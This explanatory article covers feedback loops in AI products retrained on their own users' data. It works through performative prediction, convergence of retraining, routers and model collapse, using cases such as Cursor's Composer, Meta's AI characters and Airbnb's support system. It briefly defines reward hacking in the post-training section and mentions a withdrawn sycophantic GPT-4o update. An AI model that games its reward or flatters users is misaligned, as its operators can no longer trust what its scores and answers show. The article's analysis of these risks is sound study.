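# Feedback Loops in Composite AI Systems Retrained on User Contributions

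## What a continuously retrained composite system is

A continuously retrained composite system is an AI product built from several connected models and tools, in which the operator keeps training one or more of the models on data from the product's use. Chat assistants, coding tools and customer-support services can take this form. Updates may be anywhere from hours to months apart. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, can ship a new version of its coding model Composer as often as every five hours.

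The deployed version of the system shapes the data that trains the next version, which creates a feedback loop. Such loops predate chatbots. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives credit scores, traffic estimates and online recommendations as examples of predictions that change what they predict. People click on whatever a recommender ranks highly, which makes the ranking look right, while drivers crowd onto the road that a traffic app suggests, which makes the estimate wrong. Operators cope by repeatedly retraining on new data and deploying the result, which closes the loop between model and data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) separates endogenous shifts in data, which the deployed model causes, from exogenous ones, which would have happened anyway. If a hospital's triage model changes when patients turn up, the resulting shift in the hospital's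 data is endogenous, while a shift caused by an ageing population is exogenous.

### Components and workflows

Most of the research literature calls a composite AI system a "compound AI system." The survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) defines it as a system that handles AI tasks with multiple interacting components, and treats "multi-agent system" and "language model pipeline" as overlapping names. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) sorts the components into AI models, which predict, generate or classify; algorithms, which are fixed code that dispatches requests and combines results; and tools, such as databases and search indexes.

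*Optimas* (2025) formally defines the system as a directed acyclic graph. Each component is a node, each arrow carries one component's output to another's input, and no path leads back to its start. Component *k* computes yₖ = Cₖ(outputs of its parents; vₖ), where vₖ is its configuration. The arrows in use can vary by input, so two customers' questions may take different routes through the same product. Data flows one way while the system answers a question. The feedback loop runs outside this graph, through training, and takes hours or weeks to complete.

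A workflow is a saved arrangement of components, prompts and tools that carries out a task. *Graph-Based Orchestration of Heterogeneous AI Models* (Youngblood, Dvořák et al., 2026) describes commercial software for building workflows. Its central component is the control node, a piece of logic placed before or after the models. A control node can pass data on unchanged, or select, combine or transform it first. It also configures the models downstream and sets how many responses must arrive before work proceeds. Models can be nested or run in sequence or in parallel. In one of the paper's examples, a control node sends the same prompt to ChatGPT, Llama and Gemini and passes on only what roughly matches across the three answers, to filter out fabrications. The filter works only where the models fabricate different things. If an operator retrained all three on the same logs, their mistakes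 might well become more alike, which would weaken the filter, though the paper does not test this.

NVIDIA's internal assistant, NVInfo AI, is a deployed composite system that serves more than 30,000 employees. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes its router, a language model that classifies each question and sends it to one of seven experts, which cover cafeteria menus, company policies and other topics. Other components rephrase the question, retrieve and rank documents, write the answer and attach citations. After studying users' complaints, the team replaced the router's model with a fine-tuned one about a tenth of its size. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router in ChatGPT that chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model and is "continuously trained on real signals".

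### An example: the support platform

Suppose a company runs a customer-support platform for many online shops. The shops' support teams submit workflows, such as one that looks up an order, checks the refund policy and drafts an answer. When a customer writes in, a router model picks one of the submitted workflows, and a worker model follows it to draft the reply. A judge model then selects some of the finished conversations for training. The company retrains all three models every week.

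The platform is invented. Its closest published counterpart is a support system at Airbnb. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) retrained that system's retrieval, ranking and generation models on feedback from 40 support staff, who annotated more than 5,000 cases. A language model judge filtered the feedback. However, the pilot was short, and the staff supplied judgments and documents rather than workflows.

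In either setting, a contributor is a user who supplies something that the system later uses. Feedback strength is the share of next week's training data that the current models determine. The stable signal is the part of the data that does not depend on those models, such as whether the customer's refund arrived. Fresh data is data from outside the system's own models, such as replies that human staff wrote without the models' help.

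### One round, stage by stage

A round is one full cycle of deploying, logging, selecting, training, checking and deploying again. For example, a round might begin on Monday when the company deploys version 12 of its router, worker and judge.

During the week, the platform logs questions, answers and the steps between them. Engineers need all of these to trace a bad reply from a composite system to the component that caused it. NVInfo AI records the expert chosen, the rephrased question, the retrieval results, the prompts and the time each component took.

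The next step is selection, in which a judge decides which interactions become training data. "Judge" is meant broadly here and can be a rule, a person or a model. Meta's user-made AI characters, which people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, produce far more traffic than training can use. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that filters for privacy and safety, prunes near-duplicate prompts and then adjusts the mix so that no single character supplies more than 3% of the conversations. One set of logs can also yield different training sets for different components. Airbnb filtered out 14.3% of examples before training its retrieval and ranking models, and 34.5% before training the model that writes replies.

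The training stage is post-training, the further training of a model already pre-trained on a huge body of text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual order. Developers first train a pre-trained base model to imitate good responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated kind more likely. Another method, preference learning, uses pairs of answers in which someone has marked one as better. In reinforcement learning, the ratings often come from a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which outputs people prefer. A model may learn to raise its measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking.

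Before version 13 replaces version 12, it must pass a set of checks called a release gate. One useful check is a fixed test set, whose tasks never change and never enter training, so that scores stay comparable across versions. Cursor runs each new Composer through several test suites. Meta adds an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new model for seven days while others keep the old one. At its fastest, Cursor could complete more than thirty rounds in that time, so an operator who wants to update that quickly and also run week-long A/B tests has to run the tests alongside the updates.

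The company then deploys version 13 and begins logging its conversations. A technical reason for keeping rounds short, according to Jackson and colleagues, is that the data stays on-policy, or nearly so, meaning that the version being trained is the one that generated it. They expect training on older versions' output to be harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

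Unlike in a single-model system, the worker's next training set on the support platform depends on all three models, because the router determines which conversations each workflow receives and the judge determines which of them the worker trains on. Fybish and Susnjak describe a simple version of this problem in lending, where a bank sees repayments only on the loans that its model approved. Similarly, if the router never picks a workflow, the platform has no conversations from which to tell whether that workflow would have done better.

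### What users contribute

Users can contribute parts, data, explicit ratings, and behaviour that the operator reads as a rating.

A contributed part runs inside the product. The parts are workflows on the support platform and characters at Meta, where each character has a name, traits and instructions from the user who made it. A part can also be a whole model or an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. Parts take effect immediately, before any training, and influence later training through the conversations they produce.

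The data includes conversations, corrections and documents. Airbnb's staff, for instance, flagged policies they had relied on but the system had failed to retrieve.

Explicit ratings, such as a thumbs-down, are judgments that users give deliberately, and they are scarce. NVInfo AI usually handled about 2,000 queries a week and collected 495 thumbs-down responses in three months, or roughly 2% of queries. Shukla and colleagues also found that people report failures more readily than they confirm successes.

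Behavioural data is far more plentiful. Meta trained a model to predict whether a user will continue the conversation within ten minutes of a reply. NVIDIA logs repeated queries and abandoned sessions, and OpenAI trains GPT-5's router partly on when users manually switch models. In each case the operator has to interpret the behaviour. A support customer who stops writing may have got the refund or given up, and the log looks the same either way.

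### What carries one round into the next

A round can influence the next through both the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the data, or through the data alone. In the equations below, θₜ is the weights in round *t*, θ₀ is the base model's weights and Dₜ is the data selected from round *t*. An operator who continues from the last version computes θₜ₊₁ = Train(θₜ, Dₜ), while one who restarts from the base model computes θₜ₊₁ = Train(θ₀, Dₜ). Restarting removes the direct influence through the weights, but the feedback loop remains because Dₜ still depends on θₜ.

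Every five hours, Composer updates the weights of its current checkpoint (a saved version of a model), so the weights carry the influence of earlier versions into later ones. The same holds for *DRIFT* (2025), a method for training on users' dissatisfaction in which each iteration builds on the previous checkpoint. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studies a small agent, meant for phones and laptops, whose base model never changes and whose single adapter trains further every night. In Meta's account, data appears to carry the influence instead. Training starts from the Llama 3.1 70B checkpoint, and with each new version the team rebuilds a set of high-scoring responses to recent user traffic. Models from the same development line write those responses, so earlier versions can influence later ones without passing on any weights.

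Whether each round of retraining starts from the previous weights or from the base model matters most when something goes wrong. If training continues from the previous weights, an unwanted behavior can persist after the examples that caused it are gone, until later training happens to reverse it. If training restarts from the base model, only the data carries behavior from one version to the next, so the operator can in principle delete the offending examples and retrain, provided someone can find them.

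In the published comparisons, restarting from the original model at each iteration has mostly produced better models than continuing from the last checkpoint. *Interactive Evolution* (2024) reports an average score of 58.7 across agent, mathematics and logic tasks with restarting, against 53.3 with continued training. *LLM2LLM* (2024) reports accuracy gains of up to 9% from restarting and suggests that continued training overfits a small starting data set. *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025) reports that a model started from a fine-tuned checkpoint reached 96% of the performance of one started from the base model. These results come from fixed laboratory tasks without live users and may not transfer to a product.

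Operators also mix the two approaches. Airbnb continued from the previous checkpoint but trained on old and new annotations together, which raised retrieval precision by 8% on historical data and 4% on recent data compared with training on the new annotations only. Cursor continues from the previous weights for its frequent updates, but it built Composer 2.5 on the same open checkpoint as Composer 2, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. *Diving into Self-Evolving Training for Multimodal Reasoning* (2024) points out that repeated training becomes online reinforcement learning when rounds are short and each one inherits the last one's weights and optimizer settings.

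### Three neighbours of the loop

One-off fine-tuning trains a model once on a fixed data set. The model may perform badly, but its outputs are not used to train its successor. NVIDIA did something close to this when it analyzed complaints once and then replaced its router. The process would become a loop if the team repeated it on the new router's logs.

In federated learning, many devices train copies of a model on their own data and send only the weight changes to a server, which combines them. The term describes where training happens, so a federated system may go through one round of deployment or hundreds. Kongsilp's agent also keeps the user's data on the device, but it shares nothing, so a wrong lesson affects only one person's agent, whereas on the support platform it would reach every shop by the following Monday.

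In a continuously retrained product, the model's weights change regularly, but the model need not take part in designing its own training. Composer's weights change every few hours, while Cursor's engineers rewrite the reward function. In AI systems that do AI research, models propose training methods, write the code and run the experiments, so the training process itself can improve from one generation to the next. A company can retrain a product continuously and also use models for AI research.

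### When the weights never change

A system that updates only its prompts, its memory or the documents it retrieves is harder to classify. Much work on improving composite systems takes this route. The survey *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025) points to research on language models that optimize prompts and on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its input. Suppose the support company freezes its three models but every night adds the replies that the judge approved to a store of examples for the worker. The next day, the worker imitates those examples, and the new replies that the judge approves are added to the store.

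*Mining the Self-Rewriting System* (Darbari, Salavati and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-rewriting system as a deployed system whose outputs, actions, retrieval updates, tool or policy changes, or newly released parts alter the distribution of its own future data, whether that data is used for training, evaluation, retrieval or daily operation. This definition covers continuously retrained composite systems, though retraining is only one of several ways a system can alter its future data. The paper excludes a single model that revises its own work, because it is about infrastructure in which several parts change together. It represents the dynamics as sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, aₜ), where the state *s* includes document collections, adapters, indexes, policies and release gates as well as models, and *a* is the system's actions. The form of F for such mixed systems is an open problem.

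Read literally, the definition would cover even a chatbot that nobody ever updates, if its users learned to phrase their questions differently, because its outputs would have altered its operational data. A narrower test is whether anything inside the system changes in response to the data. The frozen support platform passes that test. It is a composite system with a feedback loop and a self-rewriting system, but it is not continuously retrained, because no post-training takes place.

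The difference matters in practice because people can read a store of examples and delete entries one at a time, which nobody can do with weights. Prompts are also quick to change. When OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, it reduced the effects on a Sunday night with a new system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model). The full rollback began on Monday and took about a day. Findings about drifting data should also apply to systems with frozen weights, but findings about how repeated training affects a model's abilities may not.

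### The documented cases

Public accounts describe several live or experimental loops in some detail.

| System | What the operator retrains | What users contribute | Pace | Carrier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | One chat model | Thumbs up and down | Five major updates in about a year | Not stated | OpenAI |
| Composer | One coding model | Reactions to its edits | Up to every five hours | Weights | Jackson and colleagues |
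| Meta's AI characters | Chat model and reward models | Characters, conversations, emoji ratings, continued chatting | Eight versions in about nine months | Mainly data | Nie and colleagues |
| On-device agent | One adapter on a small model | Reactions, from simulated users | Nightly | Weights | Kongsilp |
| Airbnb's support system | Retrieval, ranking and generation models | Staff preferences, adopted replies, relevance checks, missing documents | Weeks | Weights and data | Zhao and colleagues |

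No system in the table has every feature of the support platform. Meta is the closest match on user-made parts, Airbnb on retraining several connected models, and Cursor on speed. Claims about a system that combines all these features have to be inferred from cases that each have only some of them.

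## When repeated retraining settles and when it runs away

Whether a retraining loop settles depends largely on how strongly the deployed model changes the data used to train its successor. Juan Perdomo and three co-authors introduced a framework for studying such loops, called performative prediction, in 2020. Ordinary machine learning assumes that data comes from a fixed source. Performative prediction replaces that source with a distribution map D, which gives, for each model θ, the distribution of data D(θ) that appears once the operator deploys that model. On the support platform, D(version 12) describes the conversations that customers have while version 12 is running. The operator never sees the whole map, because each deployment reveals only one point on it.

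As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasts must fail because people act on them. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. On a plot of outcome against forecast, both between 0 and 1, an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome.

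People often act on thresholds, though, which makes the outcome jump when a prediction crosses one. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a hospital that predicts which patients will be readmitted, where a high score triggers follow-up care that prevents the readmission. Suppose the hospital phones patients whose predicted risk is above 50%, and that 20% of patients return after a call but 70% return without one. If the model predicts 70%, the hospital makes the calls and 20% return. The retrained model then predicts 20%, the calls stop, and 70% return. No prediction can come true under this rule, and retraining alternates between 20% and 70% forever.

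### Stable and optimal models

A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest average loss (error score) of any model on the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. In symbols, let D(θ) be the data produced by deploying model θ, and let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss of θ on data point z. Then θₛ is stable if it minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θₛ). A performatively optimal model minimizes the performative risk, which is the average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θ), so each candidate is judged on the data that it would itself produce.

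A stable model is not always optimal. Suppose the support company can deploy a refund specialist or a generalist. While the specialist runs, customers learn to bring only refund questions. The specialist resolves 70% of these, and the generalist would resolve 65%. While the generalist runs, customers also bring easy questions about delivery. The generalist resolves 80% of this mix, and the specialist would resolve 50%. Both models are stable because each does better than the other on the questions customers bring to it, but only the generalist is optimal, since it resolves 80% of its questions and the specialist resolves 70%. A company that starts with the specialist will retrain on refund questions every week and keep finding that the specialist is the best choice.

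Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that an operator can check stability by fitting the best model to the current data and seeing whether it beats the deployed one. The operator cannot check optimality from the same data, because it does not show how people would behave under a different model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) compares a stable model to a person in an echo chamber, who hears only agreement.

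They also prove that the only stable model can be the worst one available. In a simple version of their example, deploying a model with parameter θ makes every data point z equal 0.75θ, and the loss is ½θ² − θz. For a given z, the best parameter is z itself, so each round of retraining multiplies the parameter by 0.75, and it converges to zero. But the deployed model's actual loss is ½θ² − 0.75θ² = −0.25θ², which is highest at zero. If θ can range from −10 to 10, retraining settles on a loss of 0, although either endpoint would give −25. The example is artificial, and stable and optimal models are close together when the model has little influence on the data and the loss is not very sensitive to the data.

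A deployed model can therefore lower its loss in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. Learning means fitting current conditions better, while steering means changing the data so that low loss is easier to achieve. On the support platform, the resolution rate could rise because the worker answers better or because customers with hard problems have stopped writing in.

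### How much influence retraining can absorb

The classic convergence theorem uses three quantities. The sensitivity ε is the furthest the data distribution can shift per unit of change in the model's parameters. The smoothness β is how fast the gradient of the loss changes with the data, and the curvature γ is how sharply the loss rises around its minimum. If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a unique stable model, and the distance to it is multiplied by at most εβ/γ each round. If any of the three assumptions fails, retraining may not converge. The example from Miller and colleagues meets the condition, with ε = 0.75 and β = γ = 1, so convergence is not evidence of quality.

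*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) calls the assumed restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice" and cites measurements from medicine, education and online search. Thresholds like the hospital's violate these restrictions. If the influence is strong but continuous, a stable model exists, but finding it can be as hard as finding an equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient method.

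Their solution is to have the operator randomize among several models in fixed proportions. The mixture counts as stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the pooled data. For convex losses (bowl-shaped, with no false minima), an approximately stable mixture always exists. In the hospital example, one mixture predicts a risk just above 50% two-fifths of the time and just below 50% the rest. The pooled readmission rate is then 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 70% = 50%, so the forecasts are correct on average. But they are useless to a doctor, because the hospital is now choosing at random which patients to phone.

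*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two authors, shows that many ordinary learning algorithms produce such mixtures if the operator keeps every version and picks among them at random. The newer method needs far fewer deployments to reach high accuracy, but the number grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. That is practical for a small credit-scoring model but hardly for a language model with billions of weights. A language model's loss is also not convex, and Farina and Perdomo show that without convexity even approximately stable mixtures may not exist.

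According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, deploying after every small update works well when the model's influence is weak, while gathering more data between deployments converges faster when that influence is strong. The second finding is in tension with Cursor's reason for short rounds, which was to keep the data on-policy.

### The recursion for one model

Hardt starts from a different assumption. The model's influence may be large, but some part of the outcome must not depend on the model. Take a video site that predicts how long visitors will watch each video. Let f\* be the stable signal, here the minutes that a video's quality would earn on its own, and let fₜ be the prediction in round *t*. The site gives videos with high predictions more prominence, so the average watch time is

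a f\* + b fₜ

where *a* is the weight of the stable signal and *b* is the feedback strength, the extra minutes watched for each extra minute predicted. Written this way, feedback strength need not be a share of anything. It exceeds 1 if an extra predicted minute brings in more than a minute of extra viewing.

For each video, the next model chooses the prediction *p* that minimizes the average of (p − y)² + d p², where *y* is the watch time. The first term is the prediction error. The second is regularization, a charge on large predictions whose size the operator sets through *d*. Setting the derivative to zero gives p = (average watch time)/(1 + d), and therefore

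fₜ₊₁ = (a f\* + b fₜ)/(1 + d).

A prediction that retraining leaves unchanged must equal a f\*/(1 + d − b). Each round multiplies the difference between the current prediction and this fixed point by b/(1 + d), so retraining converges from any starting point exactly when b lies between −(1 + d) and 1 + d.

Suppose quality alone would earn a video ten minutes, a = 0.1, and the first model predicts zero. The predictions then develop as follows.

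| Feedback strength *b* | Regularization *d* | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 | Round 22 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 6.5 | 9.0 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 10 | 22 | No limit |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 26 | 271 | No limit |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

With b = 0.9, the model's own influence has nine times the weight of quality, but retraining still converges to the right answer. The error shrinks by a tenth each round, so about 10% of it remains after 22 rounds. Hardt gives a hypothetical example with the same proportions, in which 90% of clicks are due to the display ranking and 10% to the item's quality.

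With b = 1.2 and no regularization, the distance from the fixed point grows by 20% each round. A fixed point still exists, at minus five minutes, so the site has a performatively stable model, but that model predicts negative watch times and retraining moves away from it. Setting d = 0.5 reduces the multiplier to 1.2/1.5 = 0.8, and the loop settles again, but at one third of the stable signal.

Regularization is usually used to stop a model from fitting noise. Here it damps the feedback, but it also makes the predictions too small. An operator who does not know *b* may regularize more than necessary to be safe. Hardt notes that d = 2b is always enough when feedback is positive, but with b = 1.2 the prediction for the ten-minute video would be about 27 seconds.

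A similar shortfall probably appears in a routing experiment. In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) retrained a small router that sends questions to either a fast or a slow mode of one frozen language model. The router drew a mode five times for each question, and the mode that produced the best answer became the training label. Answers were ranked by a fixed score, correctness minus a small deduction for length. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the slow mode averaged 0.71 and the fast mode 0.11. The router settled at sending only 56% of these problems to the slow mode, which raised the average score from 0.41 to 0.45. Sending 90% there, the maximum the design allowed, would have scored about 0.65. The likely cause is the penalty on the router's weights, which pulls its choices towards an even split.

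Feedback can also be negative, as with the hospital's phone calls, where a higher prediction lowers the outcome. Predictions then overshoot the fixed point, landing alternately above and below it. With *d* = 0, they converge to it if *b* = −0.5 and swing further from it each time if *b* = −1.2. The same recursion, with its terms reinterpreted, covers language models trained on a mixture of real and generated text. With several coupled models, a matrix of strengths replaces *b*.

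### Why rankings survive better than sizes

A site that only needs to rank videos can use normalization instead of a penalty. The predictions for all videos form a vector with one coordinate per video. After each round, the operator rescales this vector to length one before deploying it. Retraining always adds a small piece in the direction of the stable signal, and rescaling stops everything else from growing. Unless the first model's vector points exactly opposite to the signal, it turns towards the signal however large *b* is. If φ is the angle between the two, each round multiplies tan(φ/2) by at most *b*/(*a* + *b*).

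Retraining can take many rounds to correct a bad first model. Suppose two videos have qualities in the ratio 3 to 4, and the first model gives the weaker one all the credit. With the signal also scaled to length one, a = 0.1 and b = 1.2, the bound guarantees that the better video ranks first within 25 rounds. With b = 10, the limit rises to 196 rounds, or nearly four years of weekly updates.

The division removes information about overall size, so qualities of 3 and 4 produce the same arrow as qualities of 30 and 40. The support company could learn which of its workflows is best for refunds without learning whether any of them is good enough to use.

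Even the ranking can be wrong if feedback is much stronger for some items than for others. Suppose one video merits ten minutes and has b = 0.5, while another merits eight and has b = 0.9, perhaps because its thumbnail does well in prominent positions. With a = 0.1 and no penalty, the predictions settle at 2 minutes for the better video and 8 for the worse. Hardt's analysis allows for uneven feedback, but his guarantee for normalization holds only if the feedback leaves the direction of the signal unchanged, and here the direction changes.

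### Estimating feedback strength from consecutive updates

An operator can work out *b* from three consecutive versions. Subtracting one round's equation from the next shows that each change in the predictions is b/(1 + d) times the previous change. In the first row of the table, the prediction goes from 1.0 to 1.9 to 2.71, so the changes are 0.9 and 0.81. Their ratio is 0.9, which equals *b* because d = 0. The signal's contribution is then 1.9 − 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.0 minute, and the operator can calculate the stable point, 1.0/(1 − 0.9) = 10, without retraining again.

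But the method is fragile. If the signal's contribution rises once, from 1.0 to 1.1 minutes, just before the third version, that version predicts 2.81 instead of 2.71. The ratio of changes becomes 1.01, so a loop that is levelling off appears to be running away. Hardt shows that when the signal or the feedback varies over time, consecutive changes isolate *b* only if the operator knows something about how they vary.

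Gao and colleagues estimate the strength of the feedback from how the data responds to the deployed model. An operator who does not know this response can estimate it by deploying slightly altered models alongside the current one. They report the fraction of a small change in the deployed model that carries over into the next, which corresponds to b/(1 + d). It was 0.066 for the router, 0.13 in a simulation built on real data about students, and 0.57 in an artificial lending market with deliberately strong feedback. At 0.066, less than 1% of a disturbance remains after two rounds. The router experiment was stylized and had no live users, so it gives little idea of how strong the feedback would be in a commercial product.

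Feedback also passes on sampling error, since an unlucky sample in one round changes the data for the next. In the lending market, 95% confidence intervals that ignored this inherited error contained the round's true value only 89% of the time. For a single parameter with a steady carry-over *r*, the error variance builds up to 1/(1 − r²) times that of one round. At r = 0.9, an operator who treated each version's error as new would understate its typical size by more than half.

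### Testing the optimistic argument

Hardt's results support the hopeful view that continuously retraining a product, with suitable controls, will eventually identify what does not depend on the product, however strongly the product shapes its own data. Applying this conclusion to the support platform requires four premises.

*A stable signal exists.* This is plausible for refunds, because the money either arrived or did not. It is less clear for the tone of a reply, because customers may come to like whatever they are used to. With a = 0 and b = 1, the model never moves from where it started. A stable signal can also be a poor measure of quality. If customers reliably rate confident answers highly, right or wrong, the recursion will converge on confidence as surely as it would on quality.

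The main results assume unlimited data and a model that can fit the best prediction for every case. Hardt also analyses a noisier setting, in which a linear model takes one small training step on one example per deployment. The model converges to the fixed point if the steps shrink at a suitable rate. With constant steps, it fluctuates near the fixed point, at a distance that grows with the step size and the noise. Reinforcement learning is further from the theory because it trains a model to increase a reward instead of fitting an outcome. The recursion therefore describes a router or a reward model better than it describes the worker that writes the replies.

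*Every kind of case stays represented.* Deployment may make a type of case much rarer without affecting the result, as long as some cases of that type remain. Fybish and Susnjak describe sampling feedback loops, in which each round collects less data from some group until, in extreme cases, the group disappears from the training set. On the support platform, customers whose language the worker handles badly might stop writing in, and the later data would then contain nothing to correct the worker. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each mode at least a 10% chance on every draw. A company can set a similar minimum for each workflow, but it can't make customers who have left come back.

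The assumption that the environment holds still is false for nearly any real product, but the argument needs it less than its other premises. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) extends the theory to data that shifts both in response to the model and for outside reasons, replacing the fixed stable model with a moving target for retraining. Hardt shows that if the multiplier stays below some fixed number under 1, the influence of the first model fades even though the environment never settles. But if the stable point moves steadily, the recursion leaves the model 1/(1 − r) rounds' worth of movement behind it, where *r* is the multiplier. At r = 0.9 with weekly updates, the support platform's model would be about ten weeks out of date.

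The third premise seems the weakest for a product with customers who can leave, because the loop can make it false and the remaining data will not show the damage.

### Compounding, accumulating and levelling off

A gain compounds if it makes the next gain larger. In the recursion, each gain is b/(1 + d) times the one before. If this ratio is below 1, the gains shrink and their total levels off. If it is exactly 1, gains accumulate by the same amount each round, and if it is above 1, they compound. A score that rises with every version is consistent with all three cases.

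A loop that levels off can still produce large improvements. If the multiplier is 0.9, each gain is nine-tenths of the one before, so a first gain of one minute leads to a total that approaches ten minutes. An operator can calculate this limit in advance, so the term "compounding" applies only loosely.

The cases are hard to tell apart in the first few rounds. If the first round's gain is 1 and each later gain is the previous one multiplied by 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1, the total gains after three rounds are 2.7, 3.0 and 3.3, differences that ordinary measurement noise could hide. After 22 rounds the totals are 9, 22 and 71.

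Growing gains do not prove that the feedback loop is compounding. If a company doubles its training budget every quarter, each version may improve by more than the last even if the loop contributes nothing. To show compounding, the company would have to show that, with other inputs held constant, a larger gain in one round causes a larger gain in the next.

The quantity that compounds may also be worthless. In the third row of the table, watch time grows faster every round while video quality stays the same. This growth must eventually stop, if only because a day has 1,440 minutes, and *b* must fall as watch time approaches the limit. The recursion treats *b* as constant, so it can show that a loop is running away but not where it will stop.

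## Training on data the system produced itself

A model retrained only on its own output learns from a finite sample, so it reproduces the previous model with small errors. Each further round reproduces those errors and adds its own, with no outside data to correct them. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting decline model collapse. In early collapse, the model loses the rare cases in its data. In late collapse, its output narrows until it has little in common with the original data. Sampling error is the main cause, and in theory unlimited samples would eliminate it. A model too simple for the data, or a training method that fits it imperfectly, adds errors that a larger sample would not remove.

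Bias amplification and catastrophic forgetting can look similar to collapse. Bias amplification strengthens a skew that the data already had, and the output may stay fluent and varied. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an old skill through training on something new, and it can happen even when people wrote all the training data. On the support platform, collapse might mean that the worker no longer mentions an exemption that few customers need. Bias amplification might turn a slight tendency to refuse refunds to customers with poor English into a strong one. Catastrophic forgetting might make the worker worse at explaining warranties after months of training on refunds. More human-written refund conversations could help with collapse and bias amplification but make forgetting worse.

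### Replacing old data or keeping it

Shumailov and colleagues tested what happens when each generation's output replaces the previous training set. They trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They fed it the articles in blocks of 64 tokens (word fragments), recorded the 64 tokens it predicted after each block, and trained the next generation on these predictions. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, rose from 20 to 28 on the real articles. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the team mixed a random 10% of the original data into every generation, the models degraded only slightly.

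Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that data usually accumulates. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. The error on held-out stories rose with every generation when each model's stories replaced the previous training set, but stayed level or fell when they were added to it. Models trained on an equally large set of purely generated stories still got worse, though more slowly, so the larger training set did not explain the difference. For linear regression, the team proved that the error stays below a fixed limit if data accumulates, whereas earlier work had shown that it grows in proportion to the number of rounds if data is replaced.

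The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because they define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider collapse avoided if the error stays bounded, even if later models are permanently worse than the first. In their experiment with images of faces, accumulating data only slowed the rise in error. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear. That loss fits Shumailov and colleagues' definition of early collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) notes that researchers have not agreed on a definition, and argues for judging collapse in single runs, because a developer trains one sequence of models and never sees the average of many.

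*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work claiming that accumulating data only delays collapse, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of generated data can cause it. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) settle both points for one simple case, in which they estimate the mean and spread of a normal distribution from a growing pool of samples not labeled as real or generated. For each round, they divide the expected number of new real samples by the size of the pool. The error shrinks to zero exactly when the sum of these fractions over all rounds grows without limit.

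Any fixed share of real data, however small, meets this condition. If no new real data ever arrives, the mean squared error of the estimated mean stays between one and two times its initial value, so accumulation prevents a breakdown rather than only delaying it. The warning about small proportions holds only in the weaker sense that generated samples leave the estimate less accurate than the same number of real samples would.

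The results for neural networks are less clear-cut. Turgeman and Tirer also retrained an image generator on mixed pools, and its images were better than the first model's whenever some of the new data was real. But when most of the new data was generated, the improvement eventually stopped. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) likewise notes that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions.

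Among live products, Cursor and Meta train mainly on recent data, while Airbnb combines old and new. All three also use people's reactions or judgments, which are absent when a model only imitates its own output, so the laboratory results describe only part of what happens in these products.

### How quickly fresh data corrects a model

Hardt gives two formulas for language models, both of which assume unlimited samples. Let P\* be the distribution of real text, Pₜ the model's distribution in round *t*, and λ the generated share of the training data. If each round uses only fresh data and the latest model's output, then

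Pₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)P\* + λPₜ.

Training on data the system produced itself follows the one-model recursion, with real text as the stable signal. Each round multiplies the error by λ. If 20% of the data is fresh, λ is 0.8, and about 11% of the original error (0.8¹⁰) remains after ten rounds.

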